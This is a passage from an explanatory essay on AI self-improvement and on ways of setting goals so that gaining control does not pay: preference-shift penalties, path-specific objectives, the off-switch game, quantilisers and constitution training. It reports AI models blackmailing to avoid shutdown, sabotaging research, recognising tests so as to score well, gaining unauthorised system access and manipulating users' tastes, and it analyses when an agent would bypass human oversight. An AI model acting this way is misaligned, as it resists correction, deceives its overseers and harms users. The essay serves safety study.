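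The loop also has to recheck the program it is about to run. In another 72 histories, the researchers rechecked only the program that the language model would edit next, and the number of unsafe programs in operation stayed at 132 of 432. When they rechecked the program that was about to run, the number fell to zero.

Many loops keep the current program if no proposal beats it, so a program that has failed the test can stay in operation when every proposal fails too. The researchers compared this rule with a return to the original program in 14 situations where every candidate had failed, including the current program. Returning to the original restored safety in all 14, while keeping the current program restored it in none.

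The results also depended on which program the language model tried to repair. It had six rounds to fix each of 42 failed programs. When it edited the failed program each time, 14 were still unsafe at the end, compared with only one when it edited the original. The difference was largest with Qwen3 Coder, while Devstral 2 repaired its programs from either starting point.

The best general rule was *validated rollback*. If the current program fails, the loop goes back to an earlier program that passes today's tests, or stops acting if there isn't one. Having passed earlier tests isn't enough, because the old program may depend on conditions that no longer hold. In 288 matched runs, this rule ended with fully correct programs and kept much of the improvement, saving more than 43% of running costs on average, not counting the tests.

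These experiments had advantages that many real systems lack. The original program was correct, the rules about permission were explicit, and the tests measured the right thing. The news app has no version that everyone agrees is harmless, and no test for whether a ranking respects its readers' judgment. The experiment on X also suggests that restoring an earlier version of the ranker wouldn't undo its effects on readers.

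### AI's part in AI research

The largest improvement loop is at the AI companies, whose models help build the next models. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) repeats a report from Anthropic that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's merged code by May 2026. Choosing which research problems to work on remained a bottleneck.

If the report is right, a leading company's models already do much of the coding for its work. That doesn't show how much faster the research goes, because choosing problems and judging results can still limit its speed. It also doesn't show whether this feedback will grow into the intelligence explosion that Good predicted.

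Chen, Wang and Qu note that AI contributes algorithms as well as code, through systems such as AlphaEvolve, whose discoveries feed back into AI development. They also report that automated researchers write fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit, and that some get better results from one project to the next without building up any knowledge of method. In nearly all of the 1,250 papers in the survey, the system improves against a standard that it can't change, and people still check the outcomes.

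Across these papers, Chen, Wang and Qu find that self-improvement works best when something reliable, such as a proof checker, can check the result, and worst when a model evaluates itself. If that pattern holds, AI will speed up work with clear measures of success, such as coding, before other work. It is much harder to measure whether a system leaves people's judgment intact, so capability could improve faster than the safeguards that ought to accompany it.

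### Capability and control

Self-improvement directly increases a system's capability, meaning how well it can achieve a goal. It doesn't necessarily increase the system's control over what people decide, and that control can also grow without any self-improvement.

The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its score inside a sandbox, an isolated computer environment, without gaining control over anyone's decisions. Claude Code could gain control without becoming more capable when Anthropic made automated approval the default, because it could then take more actions without asking. The permission-storing program became cheaper but no more capable, yet its owner lost control because withdrawing permission no longer stopped it.

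Capable AI systems often gain control because people delegate to them. In AI research, the share of code that models write doesn't measure how much control they have gained. Researchers may keep most of the control even when AI writes most of the code, as long as they choose the questions, understand the results and reject what they don't want. But if models also propose the experiments, write the tests and summarise the results, researchers may approve each step and still have little influence on the outcome. One way to test their influence would be to change their priorities and see whether the next model changes to match.

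Replacing models more often can also increase the share of time they are used without a completed safety evaluation. Suppose a thorough evaluation takes three months and starts when a model is released. If a company replaces its model once a year, each model is in use for a quarter of that year before its evaluation is complete. Replacing it every six months raises this share to half, unless the company delays the release or finds a faster way to evaluate the model.

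## Ways of setting goals so that gaining control does not pay

A company that releases new versions of an algorithm faster than it can evaluate them could try to change the algorithm's goal so that gaining control doesn't help achieve it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, but only training on written principles has been seriously tested on commercial AI models. The evidence for the rest comes from mathematics, toy examples and simulations.

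### Making changes in taste expensive

A recommender that completely overwrote its users' tastes would still score well on clicks, provided the users kept clicking. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose to charge the recommender for such changes. They define a few "safe shifts", which are changes in taste that designers have some reason to trust, and penalise a recommender for moving people elsewhere. One safe shift is no change at all. Another is the drift that would occur if the feed showed items at random, which roughly stands in for having no recommender. The recommender then maximises the total over time of

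$$E\big[\,r(u_t, x_t) + \nu_1\, r(u_0, x_t) + \nu_2\, r(u_t^{\text{random}}, x_t)\,\big].$$

Here $r(u, x)$ is the value of item $x$ to someone with tastes $u$. The user's present tastes are $u_t$, their tastes at the start were $u_0$, and $u_t^{\text{random}}$ are the tastes they would have now if their feed had been random. The designers choose the weights $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$.

Suppose the news app has given a reader a taste for outrage. The reader now values an outraged article at 9, but would originally have valued it at 2, and would have valued it at 3 after a random feed. An ordinary article is worth 5 under all three sets of tastes. The outraged article scores higher, 9 to 5, if only present tastes count, but lower, 14 to 15, if all three sets count equally. If the designers halve the weights on the original and random-feed tastes, the outraged article scores higher again, 11.5 to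 10.

A company can't observe tastes directly, so Carroll and colleagues fit a model to past feeds and the choices people made from them. They then use it to predict how tastes would change under a recommender that nobody has deployed yet. They tested the approach on simulated users who became more predictable, and therefore easier to engage, when their tastes moved into certain regions. "Long-horizon" recommenders in this table learned to maximise the total over time:

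| Value of what users chose | Myopic | Long-horizon | Myopic with penalty | Long-horizon with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By their present tastes | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| By their initial tastes | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| By their tastes after a random feed | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by concentrating users' tastes in one region. Users' eventual choices had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. The penalty largely prevented this but reduced engagement by about 30%.

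The higher total is partly guaranteed, because the penalised recommender was trained to increase it. The method also worked in a harder test, in which the designers had only the fitted model of users to train on. The penalised recommender's true total was 15.52, compared with 3.36 for an unpenalised one trained the same way. But the fitted model estimated the unpenalised recommender's total at 7.17, more than twice the true figure. A company that relied on this model would have correctly chosen the penalised recommender but badly underestimated the harm done by the unpenalised one.

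This remedy addresses only changes in what people want, not bad advice to a person whose tastes stay the same. It also penalises welcome changes that fall outside the safe shifts, such as a love of opera that a random feed would never have produced. If another feed has already shaped a reader's tastes, the penalty protects those tastes. Carroll and colleagues also built the simulation so that a long-horizon recommender would manipulate people, so the 30% loss is weak evidence of what a real service would lose. If the real loss were anywhere near that, a company whose rivals didn't use the penalty would be under pressure to lower the weights.

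### Giving no credit for influence

A penalty works only if it outweighs the gain from influence. Farquhar and colleagues' *path-specific objective* instead leaves that gain out of the score. Let $a$ be the system's action, $\bar a$ a default action, $U$ the resulting score, and $Z$ the part of the world that the system shouldn't use to get what it is after, such as a reader's tastes. Then

$$\text{ordinary score} = E\big[U(a, Z_a)\big], \qquad \text{path-specific score} = E\big[U(a, Z_{\bar a})\big].$$

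The path-specific score measures an action's value as if the reader's tastes had developed as they would have under the default, even though the action may have changed them.

In one example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. Taking the long route is worth 1 and taking the short route is worth 10, but a person is standing in the short route, next to a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific score is calculated as if the person were still standing there, so the short route is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one.

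But if the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short way. Farquhar and colleagues consider this flexibility useful in many cases. In a feed, when readers' tastes shift as a side effect, the ranker caters to the new tastes and starts the next round from there. The news app that doubled its readers' interest in politics just by repeatedly matching its feed to the latest data would do the same under a path-specific objective.

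The method is therefore safe only if side effects are mostly harmless, a condition that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that opens when someone presses the right spots but stays shut when someone uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influence from many directions. But in the experiment on X, seven weeks of the algorithmic feed shifted opinions, which gives some reason for doubt.

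$Z_{\bar a}$ is also hard to estimate, because no experiment can measure the score beyond a single step without further assumptions. Nobody can observe a reader who gets this month's feed but has the tastes that a different feed would have produced. Designers can simulate a default recommender, assume a rule for how tastes normally drift, or treat tastes as fixed. In the simulated news service described earlier, all three methods reduced drift by similar amounts and added less than 15% to training time. Simulating the default worked slightly better than the other two, but a real company would need a trustworthy simulation of its users to do this.

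Designers must also decide which kinds of influence to exclude. Farquhar and colleagues let the recommender benefit from users' loyalty, reasoning that a good service earns it. An app that keeps people coming back out of habit would benefit from the same exemption.

### Whose judgment counts

Both remedies compare the person with a version of them that the system hasn't influenced. In the 2024 paper that introduced Bob the conspiracy theorist, Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the person judges the system's actions:

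| Objective | Who judges each step | Main fault |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at that step | Rewards converting Bob if the system counts three or more steps |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Rewards converting Bob even if it counts only one step |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early views, and may make the later person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as they would have been without the system | Can't help people improve on that course, and may still push them off it |
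| Constrained real-time reward | The person at that step, but the system may not alter how they would have changed | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the present step only | Rewards clickbait and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One version that the designers consider right | The designers have to choose it, and the system may still push people away from it |
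| ParetoUD | Every version, each with a veto | Often permits only doing nothing |

Final reward is the most permissive objective. A single conspiracy theory earns the converted Bob's +100, while doing nothing earns natural Bob's +10, and natural Bob's −100 for the theory is not counted. Carroll and colleagues think the standard way of training chatbots on human preferences resembles this objective, because people judge a reply after reading it, when flattery or a concealed error may already have affected their judgment. This happened to the simulated travellers who believed a failed booking had succeeded.

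Natural shifts reward evaluates the system at each step by the preferences the person would have had without its influence, so the system gains nothing by changing those preferences. This protects Bob, who would have kept his natural views if left alone. But it fails Derek, who would have kept dreaming of being a poet. Because the approval of his dreaming self counts at every step, the assistant turns him into an unhappy poet. It also gives Diana's AI trainer no reason to get her off the couch, because without nudges she would stay tired and dislike them. Carroll and colleagues put path-specific objectives in the same class, so the same cases count against those objectives. Privileged reward also fails Derek if the designers privilege the preferences of his dreaming self.

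Constrained real-time reward forbids any influence on how a person's judgments develop, even when that influence is welcome. For example, a language tutor would break this rule by leading a student to love the language.

ParetoUD is more discriminating. "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability, which requires that every version of the person $\theta$ do at least as well with the system's policy $\pi$ as with inaction:

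$$E_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta}(x_t)\Big] \;\ge\; E_{\text{inaction}}\Big[\sum_t R_{\theta}(x_t)\Big] \quad \text{for every } \theta.$$

Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one where no version of the person could be made better off without making another worse off. The language tutor passes if the student prefers lessons to no lessons both before and after taking them. Bob's feed fails because natural Bob scores three conspiracy theories at −300 and three steps of inaction at +30, and one version's objection is enough to rule out a policy. Diana's trainer also fails, because her scores match Bob's. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when only inaction passes, the designers should ask whether to build the system at all.

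Although these examples are tiny, one counterexample is enough to prove that an objective isn't safe everywhere. We can't tell from them how often each objective would fail with real people. Carroll and colleagues also assume that the designers already know every version of a person and how each would judge, which makes the objectives look better than they would in reality. They remain cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which self should count.

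A designer could avoid choosing among versions of a person by rewarding the person's continued ability to choose. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) argues that systems that carry out people's intentions can still narrow those people's choices, and that preserving human agency should be a separate target. One possible measure of agency is the measure of personal control from the discussion of delegation, which is high when a change in someone's goal leads to a different decision. But this would be another proxy, and a ranker could score well on it by responding to every request about the colour of the page while ignoring requests about its contents. So far, preserving agency is a research proposal without a tested method.

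### A robot that is unsure of its goal

The objectives so far give the system a definite target. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) instead considers a robot whose goal is to benefit a person but which is unsure what that person wants. The robot has a plan worth $U$ to the person. It can carry out the plan and bypass the person, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide whether to switch it off. If the person always judges the plan correctly, the three choices are worth

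$$\text{act} = E[U], \qquad \text{switch off} = 0, \qquad \text{defer} = E[\max(U, 0)].$$

Deferring to the person is never worse than the alternatives, because the person stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. The robot's goal therefore gives it a reason to leave its off switch alone.

The reason weakens as the robot learns. Suppose the agent that cuts a company's electricity bill has a plan that is worth +10 if the company would approve of its results and −10 if it wouldn't:

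| Chance that the plan is good | Act without asking | Defer to a perfect judge | Defer to someone who is wrong 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.0 | 6.0 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8.0 | 9.0 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9.0 | 9.5 | 9.0 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

Even with a perfect judge, the gain from deferring shrinks from 4 points to 0.1. With a fallible one, it eventually becomes a loss. If the plan is good with probability $p$ and the person errs with probability $e$, acting is worth $10(2p - 1)$ and deferring is worth $10(p - e)$. The agent does better by asking than by acting only while

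$$1 - p > e,$$

which means while its plan is more likely to be bad than the person is to be wrong about it.

If the agent's confidence is justified, bypassing the person gives better results on average. Doing so is dangerous when the agent is confident but mistaken. For example, an agent that learned the company's goals from a flawed proxy might be 99% sure that a harmful plan serves those goals. It would then bypass the person who could have caught the mistake.

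Later work extends this result beyond simple cases. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds a stage in which the robot learns from what the person communicates about their preferences. The robot never disables the switch if the person is fully rational. If the person isn't, the robot can leave the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty alone is not enough, though. In the last row of the table, the agent still has a 1% doubt but does better by acting.

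This remedy mainly addresses the route to control through resources and options, since a robot that benefits from oversight has no reason to resist shutdown. It can also keep delegated decisions reversible. It takes people's time and attention, and much of its value depends on how attentive they are. Anthropic's testers approved 86% of the dangerous commands inserted into their sessions, and an agent has little to gain by deferring to someone who approves most dangerous commands. Designers could keep the agent permanently unsure of what the person wants, but it would then keep asking about things it should already know. The game also treats the person's wishes as fixed. An agent that can change those wishes could let its owner keep the switch after influencing them not to use it.

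These are theorems about a game between two players. To apply them, a developer would have to train a model that actually treats its goal as unknown and whose uncertainty matches its chance of being wrong.

### Choosing among ordinary actions

A designer can also keep the goal unchanged but limit how hard the system pursues it. In *New paper* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, announced one such proposal, the *quantiliser*, by its researcher Jessica Taylor. Taylor's example is a system told to make money on the stock market, with no regard for whether it causes a crash.

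A quantiliser starts from a *base distribution* $D$, which gives the probability of each action in ordinary behaviour, for instance what competent employees do in the same job. It ranks those actions by score, keeps the best fraction $q$, and picks one of them at random in proportion to how common it is. Leaving aside actions exactly on the boundary, the probability of choosing action $a$ is

$$Q(a) = \begin{cases} D(a)/q & \text{if } a \text{ is in the best fraction } q,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

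A quantiliser can therefore make an action, or a group of actions, at most $1/q$ times as likely as it is among ordinary actions. If 1 in 10,000 ordinary actions seizes control, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ picks such an action at most 1 time in 1,000. A maximiser picks one whenever it scores highest, however rare such actions are.

If ordinary actions score evenly between 0 and 100, the trade-off looks like this:

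| Fraction kept ($q$) | Average score | Highest chance of seizing control |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1 | 95 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 99.5 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.0001 | 99.995 | No limit |

Choosing from the best tenth of ordinary behaviour brings most of the benefit, and selecting more strictly raises the score only a little while adding a lot of risk. A cautious quantiliser loses more where outstanding results come from very rare actions, because it will seldom find them.

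The guarantee covers only one choice. An agent that makes 1,000 independent choices, each with a 1-in-1,000 risk of seizing control, has about a 63% chance of doing so at least once. A quantiliser could choose a whole plan at once, but then the designers would need to know how common each kind of long plan is.

An improvement loop can remove the protection altogether. Suppose a company trains each new version on the best tenth of the previous version's actions and treats the result as the new base distribution, meaning ordinary behaviour. The limit rises tenfold each round, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, then to 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and disappears after the fourth. To preserve the limit, the company has to keep using the original base distribution.

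Quantilisers do not protect against harm that is already common. If a tenth of ordinary replies flatter the user, a quantiliser with $q = 0.1$ may flatter every time. The method is therefore better suited to preventing rare seizures of power than to preventing the everyday influence of feeds and chatbots.

Quantilisation also fails if the base distribution makes power-seeking common. Turner and Tadepalli's results on retargetable decision procedures apply to quantilisers as well. Suppose shutdown is one of ten equally likely outcomes and the other nine require staying on. With $q = 0.1$, the quantiliser keeps only the best outcome, just as a maximiser would, and under most rearrangements of the goal's values across the outcomes, the best one requires staying on.

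One participant in a discussion on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, calls training a quantiliser an open problem. A partial solution is to sample ten replies from an existing model and use the highest-scoring one. This makes any rare kind of reply at most ten times as common, but it does not explain how the existing model came to behave as it does.

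### Teaching a model principles

Developers of language models increasingly describe in words what a model should value, instead of trying to capture it in a formula. The training text can explain which actions are right and why. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach at Anthropic, whose *constitution* for Claude explains how the model should act and why.

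The researchers wanted to fix a fault in Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. They concluded that the main cause was the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chat and didn't cover situations in which the model could use tools. Without guidance for such cases, the model seemed to treat the test as the start of a dramatic story and behave like the AI characters in its training data. It misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

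They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed a person for a crime:

| Additional training | Harmful actions |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 examples of behaving well in similar tests | 15% |
| Similar examples that also reason about ethics and values | About 3% |
| The same kind of examples, with almost three times as much text | About 1% |
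| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

The model learned surprisingly little from examples of correct behaviour alone, even though they closely resembled the test. Adding the reasons for the behaviour helped much more. In the advice examples, a user faces the dilemma and the model only gives an opinion. These examples look nothing like the test, yet they worked as well as the largest set of test-like examples with one twenty-eighth as much text. Their quality was crucial, and the rate of harmful actions was 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution.

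The advice also improved the model's results on a broader automated audit. Training directly on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on such audits, so it mainly made the problem harder to detect.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut its blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

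These results are most relevant to the route to control through resources and options, because the tests give a model an incentive to protect itself or to harm others for the sake of its task. Principles could also discourage a model from flattering users or taking over their moral decisions, but these tests don't measure either behavior. The method needs little extra training text, but it leaves the company to decide which principles an assistant used by millions of people will follow.

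Anthropic has used these methods in every production model since Claude Opus 4.5 and reports large improvements, but the evidence is limited by what the tests can detect. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0% for misalignment on Anthropic's existing tests largely because it had become better at recognising them. When researchers partly suppressed that recognition inside the model, the rate rose to about 8%. Sonnet 4.5 had also trained on imitations of the blackmail tests, which made it especially likely to do well on them. *Teaching Claude Why* used models for its main experiments that had finished their initial training before the tests became public, so they couldn't have read about the tests, but they might still have noticed that a situation was artificial.

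Later models have misbehaved outside fictional dilemmas. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The models were running without their usual cyber safeguards, and in some cases a configuration error had given them internet access. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. A model that put its principles first should have stopped when the task required breaking in.

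In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which examples that imitated the test generalized badly but examples of reasoned advice generalized well. A developer can't yet tell in advance how well a new set of examples will generalize. Checking afterwards is also getting harder because newer models, Lindsey reports, can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

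Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in training that rewards cheating. For example, a company may teach its chatbot to respect users' judgment and not to flatter them, and then retrain it every month on users' approval. Each round of retraining can still reward flattery.
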